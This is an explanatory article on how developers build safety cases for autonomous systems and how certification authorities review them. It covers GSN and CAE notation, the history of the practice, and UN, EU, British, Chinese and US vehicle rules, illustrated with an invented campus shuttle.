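# Assurance cases between developers and certification agencies in safety-critical autonomous systems

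## What an assurance case is and who exchanges it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is acceptable safety. The developer of a reactor protection system or a driverless vehicle writes the case, and a public authority reads it, often with help from independent assessors, before deciding whether the system may operate. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence as industries where certification increasingly requires an assurance case.

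Definitions of an assurance case vary a little. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body whose working group maintains one of the main notations, defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as a "reasoned and compelling" argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as its makers intend in a particular use and setting. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, put more emphasis on the reader. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) says a safety case has to communicate its argument clearly, usually to a third party such as a regulator. Kelly also stressed the words "acceptably" and "context". A system can only be "acceptably" safe because absolute safety is unattainable, so somebody has to set a level of tolerable risk. Context matters because almost anything is unsafe in the wrong place, including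 Kelly's example of an ordinary house brick.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

One invented example is a driverless shuttle that runs on a fixed campus route, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h. Its main hazard is striking a pedestrian at a crossing without signals. Drawing a very small piece of its safety case takes four boxes.

| Box | Text in the box |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk that the shuttle strikes a pedestrian at the crossing is acceptably low. |
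| Context | Fixed campus route, daylight, speed up to 25 km/h. |
| Argument | The shuttle detects a pedestrian early enough and stops in the distance that remains. |
| Evidence | Report on track tests with a moving pedestrian dummy. |

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, so a heading such as "Pedestrian safety" is not a claim. Claims can be about the system or about the work behind it, such as "Unit testing is complete", an example from the safety consultancy Adelard's guide *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The evidence box holds only a reference to the test report, because the report may run to hundreds of pages.

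The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the safety objectives, and safety cases often lack it. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that many had pages of failure analysis but little explanation of how it related to the objectives, so readers had to guess. Kelly observed that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case.

Context defines the conditions under which the claim must hold. The context box in the table does not mention rain, so the claim covers wet tarmac as well as dry, and tests on a dry track would support only part of it. The developer can either test in the wet or write "dry road" into the context and keep the shuttle in its depot when it rains.

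### Two notations and how to read them

Many engineers write assurance cases in ordinary prose. For large cases, engineers commonly draw diagrams using either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, or Adelard's Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). GSN and claim trees differ more in vocabulary than in substance, and *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, on the British defence ministry's guidance site ASEMS Online, treats them as similar techniques for the same job.

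| GSN element | Shape | What it holds | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower claims support a higher one | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that defines or limits a claim or strategy | Text within the claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | No separate basic element |
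| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | No separate basic element |

GSN has two kinds of arrow. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it, while an arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of". In CAE diagrams, arrows usually run from the evidence up to the claim. GSN arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

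The four boxes of the shuttle fragment do not quite make a legal GSN diagram. SCSC allows a strategy to point only to goals, never straight to evidence, so the author has to write out the lower claims that the argument box ran together. With invented distances, the result looks like this:

- Goal 1: The risk that the shuttle strikes a pedestrian at the crossing is acceptably low.
  - Context: fixed campus route, daylight, speed up to 25 km/h.
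  - Strategy: argue separately over detecting the pedestrian and stopping.
    - Goal 2: The shuttle detects a pedestrian at the crossing from at least 20 metres away.
      - Solution: detection test report.
    - Goal 3: From 25 km/h, the shuttle stops within 12 metres of detecting a pedestrian.
      - Solution: braking test report.

A reader starts with Goal 1 and its context, which applies to everything beneath it, then reads the strategy and checks whether Goals 2 and 3 together guarantee Goal 1. They don't, although the diagram implies that they do. Somebody can step off the kerb when the shuttle is eight metres away, and the ability to spot a person at 20 metres doesn't help then. The author needs another goal for people who appear at short range, and can mark it with a small hollow diamond, the GSN symbol for "undeveloped", until there is an argument for it. Only after checking the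 reasoning does the reader turn to the circles and check whether each report establishes the goal above it, for example for a child as well as for an adult-sized dummy.

Both notations let the author leave out the box that explains the reasoning. Adelard permits this when the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. Leaving it out is sensible among colleagues but riskier when the case goes to outsiders, because an official may not understand a step that is obvious to a braking engineer.

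GSN shows more clearly what an argument's author is asserting, but SCSC notes that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Kelly reported that companies that adopted the notation found that engineers, assessors and certification authorities understood the arguments better and agreed on them sooner. Kelly helped to develop the method and was relaying adopters' experience, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

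### Listed requirements and argued goals

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. Those regulations are broadly either prescriptive or goal-based. Under prescriptive certification, the authority lists requirements and the developer shows that the system meets them. A rule might require the shuttle to stop within 12 metres from 25 km/h on a dry, level surface, for example. Under goal-based certification, the authority sets a goal, such as an acceptably low risk to pedestrians, and leaves the developer to argue that the system meets it.

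Prescriptive rules and goal-based cases differ partly in who does the reasoning. Kelly described prescriptive requirements as a high-level safety argument that a third party has already made, namely that meeting them gives some degree of safety. The committee that wrote the stopping rule presumably had reasons for choosing 12 metres, but the rule does not record them and the developer need not know them. This works well for familiar machines, because many experts have reviewed the rule, every applicant faces the same one, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. But if a new design is dangerous in a way the committee never considered, the developer can comply with every line and still build something unsafe. A goal-based case can address the particular dangers of a new design, but each case is a one-off, and perhaps only a handful of people outside the company will ever examine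 it closely.

Britain moved towards setting safety goals and expecting arguments that they had been met largely after accidents. *Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2020) traces the explicit use of such arguments to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of dictating methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. It "profoundly influenced" the British approach to major hazards on land, according to Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator.

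The older style lasted longer offshore. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster destroyed a major North Sea oil platform and, by HSE's count, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. In Kelly's reading of Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash, the companies had standards and had not ignored safety, but they had failed to show that they had thought about it systematically. Requiring companies to present an argument addresses that failure directly.

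The duty came with little guidance on what a good argument looks like. By the mid-1990s, *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, was describing cases that kept growing in size, complexity and cost. When the three York researchers studied industrial examples, they had to annotate and cross-reference the text themselves to find the argument. Researchers at York responded with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which they began developing in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue in practice. At Adelard, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) set out their own method in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*. Engineers soon used GSN for the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce Trent engine controls and London Underground's Jubilee Line extension, and its users published a common standard in 2011.

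Few regimes today are purely one kind or the other. The UN regulation on automated driving keeps some tests but, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". In June, UN News (2026) reported that the regulation had been adopted, and governments may object to it until late January 2027 under the United Nations notification (2026).

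### The parties

A case passes between organisations that know different things and want different things from it. For the shuttle they would look roughly like this.

| Party | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design, the test results, the problems still open | Permission to operate, soon, without giving away trade secrets |
| Supplier, such as the sensor maker | How its own part works and fails | To sell the part widely and limit its liability |
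| Operator, here the campus | The route, and how people behave on it | A service that runs, with clear rules on when to stop it |
| Authority | The law, other applicants' cases, accident reports | A decision it can defend afterwards |
| Technical service or independent assessor | Test methods, and how earlier cases went wrong | Enough access to reach a finding it can sign |
| Public | Its own habits at the crossing, and little about the design | Safe streets, and someone who answers for a collision |

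A technical service is an organisation that an approval authority appoints to carry out tests and inspections for it. Independent assessors may instead work for the developer, which pays them. Their degree of independence then depends on the contract.

The developer knows the most about the system but is also the party asking for approval. The authority cannot rebuild the shuttle to check it, so it depends on what the developer chooses to set out and on its power to ask for more. The developer in turn depends on others. In the usual workflow that Wei and colleagues describe, system engineers write requirements, safety engineers analyse them for hazards and derive safety requirements, designers respond with measures such as redundancy or monitoring, and the case refers to all of it. If the sensor maker changes its software, a high-level claim in the shuttle's case may lose its support, and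 the developer finds out only if somebody has tracked how the claim depends on that software.

Most members of the public will never read a safety case, so organisations and the authority itself represent their interests. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, pressed regulators to keep system limits, responsibility and liability clear. It also argued that showing a vehicle can perform a driving task does not prove that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it safely, a point that applies equally to those who write safety cases.

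### Operating conditions, residual risk and autonomy

For an automated vehicle, the most important context is its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speed. UN rules on driver assistance, in the text on EUR-Lex, treat an automated driving system as by definition able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD without further input from the driver. An ODD therefore commits the developer to handling those situations, as well as limiting where and when the system can be used. If the developer writes "campus route, daylight", the shuttle has to cope with the cyclists, delivery vans and graduation crowds that can reasonably be expected in those conditions.

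A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One example, usually shortened to "striking a pedestrian", is a shuttle that is moving towards an occupied crossing and will not stop in time. The developer looks for measures against the hazard, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. One obvious measure is to reduce speed. If the shuttle is travelling at 25 km/h, or about seven metres per second, and takes half a second to react, it might stop in 12 metres overall. From 10 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, it would need a little under three metres. Slowing down near the crossing would protect most people who step out unexpectedly, though not someone who appears two metres ahead. Kelly expected a safety case to state the residual risk for each hazard and compare it with an agreed criterion. In Britain the developer may also have to argue that the risk is as low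 as reasonably practicable, which depends partly on the cost and difficulty of reducing it further.

This pattern developed around machines whose possible failures were fairly well established. Kelly's worked example is the control system of an industrial press, where one hazard is that the press closes unintentionally after the point of no return. An analyst can trace the component failures that would cause this and test for them. If a vehicle or aircraft met something its designers had not foreseen, a trained person was normally at the controls, examined and licensed under a different part of the law.

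Autonomy weakens both supports. Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make and act on its own decisions without human supervision or control. The shuttle has high autonomy on their scale because it performs all its planned functions within its area and the operator may safely leave it alone. The software now makes the judgements that a licensing examiner would once have tested in a driver, so the developer's case has to cover them. Fisher and colleagues also argue that certifiers sometimes have to consider why a system acted as it did. For example, a car that speeds because it has misread the limit and a car that speeds to avoid a crash look the same on a speed trace. In 2020 they found that most existing standards offered little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

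Listing the situations a system may face is the longer-lasting difficulty. SCSC illustrates the assumption symbol with the sentence "All credible hazards have been identified", attached to an argument that the developer has eliminated every hazard. A good analyst can defend that assumption for the press, but a campus crossing has umbrellas, scooters, people walking backwards while filming their friends, and combinations of these that nobody will write down beforehand. Even a complete list would become outdated, because the surroundings change and some systems adapt to them while in use. Wei and colleagues conclude that cases for autonomous systems have to be living documents, and that developers should move part of the checking from design to operation.

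## What authorities ask for and what they decide

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules that make the safety case central to approving an automated vehicle. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, under which an authority approves a design before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has much the same technical content but a weaker legal effect. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm Covington for Inside Global Tech, explains the difference. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and each accepts the others' approvals. A GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each government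 decides whether and how to adopt it.

Both apply to systems that carry out the whole driving task within a defined ODD, including those in cars that hand control back to a driver at the edge of the ODD and those in vehicles with no driver. Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from quadricycles to buses and lorries, so the invented campus shuttle would need approval in a country that applies the regulation.

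### What the UN safety case must contain

The manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case and a safety management system, which is its organised set of processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risk.

Section 7.3 of the regulation sets out the contents of the case. Several of its paragraphs appear in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page by a company that sells software for measuring test coverage. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which lists late changes to the parallel GTR text, adds the last item below. The developer has to explain:

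- how it finds and generates driving scenarios, including normal ones, critical ones that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and ones in which part of the system fails;
- how it selects scenarios for testing, including those in which the vehicle has to start a fallback response, such as pulling over;
- what "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge whether its tests cover the ODD reasonably well;
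- how each automated feature responds to a failure, for example by relying on a second system or by shutting down some functions.

In a normal scenario at the shuttle's crossing, a pedestrian waits at the kerb and then walks across. In a critical scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van eight metres ahead of the shuttle. In a failure scenario, the forward camera might cut out just as a pedestrian starts to cross.

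Coverage is how much of the range of foreseeable situations the tests represent, which is different from the number of tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer thinks four things matter at the crossing: the distance at which the pedestrian appears (five values), the shuttle's speed (four values), whether the pedestrian is an adult, a child or a wheelchair user, and whether the road is wet or dry. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. A simulator could run all of them thousands of times overnight. But if its tyre model is valid only on dry tarmac, the simulations provide no evidence for the 60 wet combinations, however many runs the developer reports. Twelve wet tests on a track would help, but the developer would still have to argue that they represent all 60. The June changes to the GTR text are relevant here because they require manufacturers to document the scope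 and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes require coverage of the ODD. They do not rule out miles driven as evidence, although Foretellix interprets the regulation that way. A developer could presumably still use road mileage to support a claim about how often people step out at the crossing.

### How audit, track tests and road tests fit together

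The manufacturer runs simulations, track tests and road tests, and includes the results in its case. The authority, or a technical service working for it, then reviews the case and may run its own tests on the vehicle to confirm what the manufacturer reported.

Section 8.3 of the regulation sets the terms of that review. In the passages that Foretellix quotes, a safety case is robust only if the tests give "reasonable coverage" of the conditions the vehicle can be expected to meet where it will run, including those at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD. The shuttle's ODD is limited to daylight, so its developer would have to show what happens if a storm darkens the sky when the shuttle is halfway round the route. Assessors also check the tests for "coverage, consistency, and relevance", and verify that simulation, track and road results together are enough to support the claims in the case.

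It makes sense to assess the three kinds of test together because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulation is the only practical way to test 120 combinations. A track test with a dummy can show whether the simulator's braking figures are right. Driving the actual route reveals situations nobody thought to simulate, but no responsible engineer would have a real child run out. The audit deals with the company. UN News reported that the rules require audited safety management systems covering a system's full life cycle, and regulators also audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios, according to Inside Global Tech. An auditor might ask who at the shuttle company would hear about a near miss, and whether that person can stop the service.

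Some assessments may not include a track test by the authority. In June the drafters amended the GTR so that its detailed rules on confirmatory track tests apply when somebody conducts or requires such a test. An assessor in a country that adopts the GTR could therefore base a decision largely on the manufacturer's evidence.

In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain listed mismatches between the regulation's requirements, in sections 6 and 7, and the assessment provisions in section 8. Some requirements have no assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement, so two careful authorities could check different things when reviewing the same case. Britain asked whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

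Mutual recognition makes this matter more. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to admit a driverless vehicle even if nobody in its administration is equipped to judge the safety case behind the approval.

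Britain and its approval agency have also begun to consider approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell one system to several vehicle makers without a full assessment each time. Their paper lists the problems: requirements that are hard to divide between supplier and vehicle maker, companies that might withhold information from each other, and doubt about who is legally responsible. The shuttle's braking distance, for example, depends on both the driving software and the brakes another company fitted.

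### Legal status and guidance

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force because countries can object until late January 2027. Under the United Nations notification of 30 July 2026, it will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations object by then. On that date, it will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from then. UN News reported in June that the new framework would probably take effect in about a month, but that was too early for this regulation, which is part of the framework.

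The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating an established global technical regulation (GTR) into national law, in whole or in part. A country that finds it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

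Terms such as "reasonable coverage" leave much to judgement, so the forum's working party on automated vehicles has been preparing a guidance and interpretation document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document explains the rules and gives examples without adding obligations. The working party sent a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's November session, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. The regulation could come into force before its official guidance is adopted.

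One proposal for the guidance, summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the level of safety of a "competent and careful human driver", taking national differences into account. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody has agreed on figures for how soon such a driver brakes for a child at a crossing. But it lets the applicant choose part of the standard by which the authority will judge it.

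The drafters are also planning at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. The shuttle's argument would also not fit such a model, because it treats detecting a pedestrian and stopping for one as separate claims. If the software has no separate detection step, the developer has nothing to test for the first claim and must divide the argument in some other way.

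### The EU, Britain, China and the United States

The European Union already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles on a predefined route between fixed points, and automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a designated car park. The shuttle fits one of the first two categories. The Commission described the manufacturer's documentation as a supplement to the regulation's performance requirements and tests, so it gave tests a more central place than the UN drafters did.

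An applicant fills in a numbered information document. Entry 17.1.1 covers the ODD, 17.3.2 the sensors and their installation, and 17.7.2 the selection of normal, critical and failure scenarios. In entry 17.6.1 the manufacturer states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, which is the top claim of a safety case. The approval authority or its technical service then assesses the system against the technical specifications. Approval does not give the applicant a right to run a service on a particular street, because member states keep their powers over traffic and local transport. The shuttle would need one decision about its design and, usually, another about its operation.

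The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The main practical change was to remove the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). This change does not help the shuttle. The amendment also brought several definitions closer to the UN framework, according to the recitals on the Norwegian site Europalov.

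Unlike the UN rules, the original EU text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. On a natural reading, the comparison includes tired and distracted drivers. A competent and careful driver is a stricter comparison, but a developer can look up accident rates only for actual drivers, such as those of ordinary minibuses.

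Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs ordinary approval, and the Secretary of State then decides whether to authorise it as self-driving, based on whether it can travel autonomously both safely and legally. In judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, which is still a draft. The Act requires the statement to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers (nearly the same phrase as the UN's), and for roads in Great Britain that are safer with those vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns the whole road network, so no developer could establish it in a safety case for one shuttle, and tracking it falls to the government.

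The Act leaves much of the detail of applications to later regulations. In 2022 the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland had recommended that applicants submit a safety case. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, proposed that a safety case report should cover the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the testing and the safety management system. The report would also include an argument that the evidence is complete enough to support the claims. Under the Act, companies can commit a criminal offence by withholding safety information or by supplying information that is false or misleading. A developer who leaves failed braking tests out of the case therefore risks prosecution as well as refusal.

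China has made its version a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. A Chinese representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with conditional automation, where a person must be ready to take over, or high automation, where the system needs no such person within its ODD. It takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the standard, a highly automated vehicle that cannot continue must turn on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or within its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard thus specifies part of what a developer elsewhere might have to argue for.

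In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not need the regulator's approval before selling them. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) places the main burden of evidence before sale under type approval and after sale under self-certification, in the reports that the regulator searches for signs of trouble. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that the federal standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A company can certify that its vehicle meets every applicable standard without showing the federal government any argument that the software drives safely, although individual states may impose conditions on testing and operation.

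NHTSA does make decisions in advance when a vehicle departs from the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. To deploy such a vehicle commercially, the manufacturer applies for an exemption on one of four legal grounds. One is that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as non-exempt vehicles. NHTSA has to invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out a procedure that now pairs the exemption with an operational authorization. The agency fits this authorization to what the system can do at the time and can change it later, so the American process starts to resemble approval, at least for these vehicles. A shuttle without a steering wheel, for example, might start on one quiet route and get permission for a busier one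 after a year.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, last issued in 2017. It announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it would release drafts one chapter at a time. "Safety Case" is on the list of possible chapters that NHTSA presented to the UN working group in October 2026, and the public can comment until at least 31 July 2027. The guidance may influence what companies write, but it would not require them to submit a safety case. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, told NHTSA that it supports the preference in the UN's draft GTR for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. NHTSA has separately announced that it is starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems.

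### Nuclear power, rail, aviation and medical devices

Other industries divide the work differently, and not all of them ask for a safety case.

| Sector and example | Who writes | Who reviews | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: a British power station | The company that holds the site licence | The Office for Nuclear Regulation | Whether the company may proceed to the next stage, such as commissioning |
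| Rail: a European signalling system | The supplier, commonly under the standard EN 50129 | An independent safety assessor | Whether the railway or safety authority accepts the system for service |
| Civil aviation: a new airliner | The manufacturer, mainly as plans, analyses and compliance reports | The aviation authority, which leaves many checks to approved people or organisations within the industry | Whether the authority issues a type certificate |
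| Medical devices: a pacemaker in the EU | The manufacturer, as technical documentation | A notified body, which the manufacturer pays | Whether the notified body issues the certificate needed for sale |
| Medical devices: an infusion pump in the US | The manufacturer, with a safety assurance case that official guidance recommends | The Food and Drug Administration | Whether the agency clears the pump for sale |

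The British nuclear regulator deals with the same licensee for decades and can hold up the work at several points, so it can raise a weak answer from one stage again at the next. A notified body makes a more limited decision about a product and depends on manufacturers for its income, although public authorities supervise it and can withdraw its status. A UN type approval for the shuttle would be closer to the aviation model, in which the authority approves a design and the manufacturer then builds many copies.

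DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not call for an assurance case, although articles on assurance cases often list it among the standards that do. Published in 2011, it sets objectives that depend on how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. Software has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic and 26 if its failure would have only minor effects. The applicant agrees a plan with the authority, carries out the work and submits a summary of it. For the most critical software, the tests have to show, among other things, that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

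DO-178C mentions assurance cases as one way to justify an alternative method of meeting its objectives, which is probably the source of the confusion. Michael Holloway of NASA has worked to reconstruct the standard's implicit argument in a project called *Explicate '78*, which would have been unnecessary if applicants were already writing that argument down. In Kelly's terms, the committee that wrote the standard made the argument in advance, and an applicant supplies evidence for it.

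The exception could become important for autonomous aircraft. Under DO-178C, engineers trace code back to detailed requirements, but nobody can trace the individual weights of a neural network to a requirement such as "recognise a runway". A developer who wants to use such a network has to propose another way to show that it is safe, and an assurance case is a natural form for that proposal.

### Free-form cases and fixed templates

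An authority that wants a safety case has to decide how much of its form to prescribe. HORIBA MIRA preferred to let developers choose their own assurance methods, arguing that a safety case report would still give the regulator a record it could examine closely. The opposite approach is to outline the argument once and have every applicant follow that outline.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has moved towards the second approach for drones. For flights that carried more risk than the basic rules allow, an operator used to submit an operating safety case in three volumes, covering its operations, the aircraft and its systems, and the risks. The headings were standard, but the operator made its own argument for why the remaining risk was acceptable. In April 2025 the authority introduced a replacement, UK SORA, which is its version of an international method called the Specific Operations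 Risk Assessment.

Under UK SORA the operator works through a fixed sequence:

1. It describes the flight and the aircraft.
2. It finds a ground risk class, which depends on the size and speed of the drone and on how many people live or gather below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class.
3. It finds an air risk class, from *a* to *d*, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
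4. It looks up the two classes in a table to get a level from I to VI. Ground class 4 and air class *b*, for example, give level III.
5. It shows that it meets a list of safety objectives, such as crew training and maintenance. A higher level demands more of the operator and stronger proof, from the operator's own declaration up to checks by a third party.

The table in the fourth step replaces much of the reasoning that an operator used to write out. A small surveying firm no longer has to invent a theory of acceptable risk, and an official can compare two applications line by line. Missing evidence is also easier to spot because every application has a place for it. However, operators now share any errors in the method. If the table underrates the risk of some kind of flight, it does so for every operator who flies that way, whereas separate free-form cases would at least contain different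 mistakes. An operator near the boundary between two classes also has a reason to choose whichever population figure puts its flight in the lower one, and the assessor has to check for that.

UK SORA suits drones fairly well because drones mostly harm outsiders by falling on somebody or hitting an aircraft. A road vehicle operates close to people all day, and the dangers depend on details of the street. It would be difficult to reduce the shuttle's crossing to a speed class and a pedestrian class without leaving out the parked van that hides people from view.

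Authorities can prescribe the headings of a safety case and leave the reasoning to the developer. EN 50129, the railway signalling standard, divides a safety case into six parts: the definition of the system, quality management, safety management, technical safety, related safety cases and a conclusion. The supplier makes its argument within those parts. The UN draft similarly specifies subjects that the case must address and leaves the manufacturer to argue that its coverage is reasonable. Standard entries would work well for the shuttle's ODD, software version, braking distances and test reports, since every applicant has these and an assessor will want to compare them. The developer would still need room to explain what happens when the university puts up a marquee beside the crossing for graduation week and pedestrians step out from behind it.

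## How the developer builds the argument and its evidence

Even where the law prescribes the headings of a safety case, the developer has to supply the argument. The developer usually defines the operational design domain (ODD), identifies hazards, sets safety requirements, splits the top claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence and records its assumptions, in roughly that order. It then revisits earlier steps, often several times, because a component chosen late in the design, such as a camera, may fail in a way that nobody considered when listing the hazards.

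The best time to start building the argument is before there is anything to test. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, recommended drafting a template of the whole argument, including the kind of evidence each claim will need and the criteria it must meet. If the shuttle's developer writes in January that the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, it cannot quietly raise that limit to three after seeing the test results in June.

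### Published methods to start from

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the University of York that runs alongside the engineering work. Its eight stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept for operating safely, safety requirements, the design, failures the design could introduce, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a ready-made piece of GSN with blanks such as "{hazardous scenario}" for the developer to fill in.

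SACE stops at the requirements for individual components. For components that learn from data, York has a companion method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) later worked through the method's six stages for a road-sign detector.

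The first edition of UL 4600, an American standard, is UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). It requires a safety case built on claims and gives long lists of prompts about what a reader should expect the case to cover. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a top-level argument designed to meet UL 4600. Wagner and Carlan both worked at Edge Case Research, which advises vehicle developers and assesses their systems.

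| Method | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | Activities and argument patterns for a whole autonomous system before deployment | Component development, management of safety in operation, the definition of "sufficiently safe" |
| AMLAS | Activities and argument patterns for one machine-learned component | The rest of the vehicle; its main focus is models trained on labelled examples before use |
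| UL 4600 | Criteria and prompts for assessing a case | The shape of the argument and the choice of technology |
| Open Autonomy | An argument covering the company, the design and operation, with indicators to monitor | Cybersecurity; the company also kept its templates for work products private |

A developer can combine these frameworks. For example, Wagner and Carlan suggest using AMLAS patterns to fill in the lower parts of their own argument. They also treat the organisation as part of the argument, whereas SACE concentrates on the system and assumes an ordinary safety process is already in place. Older car standards can still support the argument. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, though *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers them insufficient for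 higher levels of automation.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that conformity with UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the developer. The developer does not have to show the safety case to anyone else. An authority that receives only the assessment report learns how far the case met the standard, but not the case's argument.

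### Fixing the ODD

The shuttle's developer first chooses how wide to make the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the shuttle is designed to operate. A wider ODD lets the shuttle run on more days but gives the developer more to prove. The developer limits the ODD to dry roads.

Choosing the level of detail is harder. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus whose ODD lists only "people". This may miss differences between adults and children that affect safety, so the two need separate entries. However, each distinction multiplies the work. Adding "with or without an umbrella" would double the 120 combinations of conditions at the crossing to 240. A reasonable rule is to separate two things when the sensors or the vehicle could respond to them differently.

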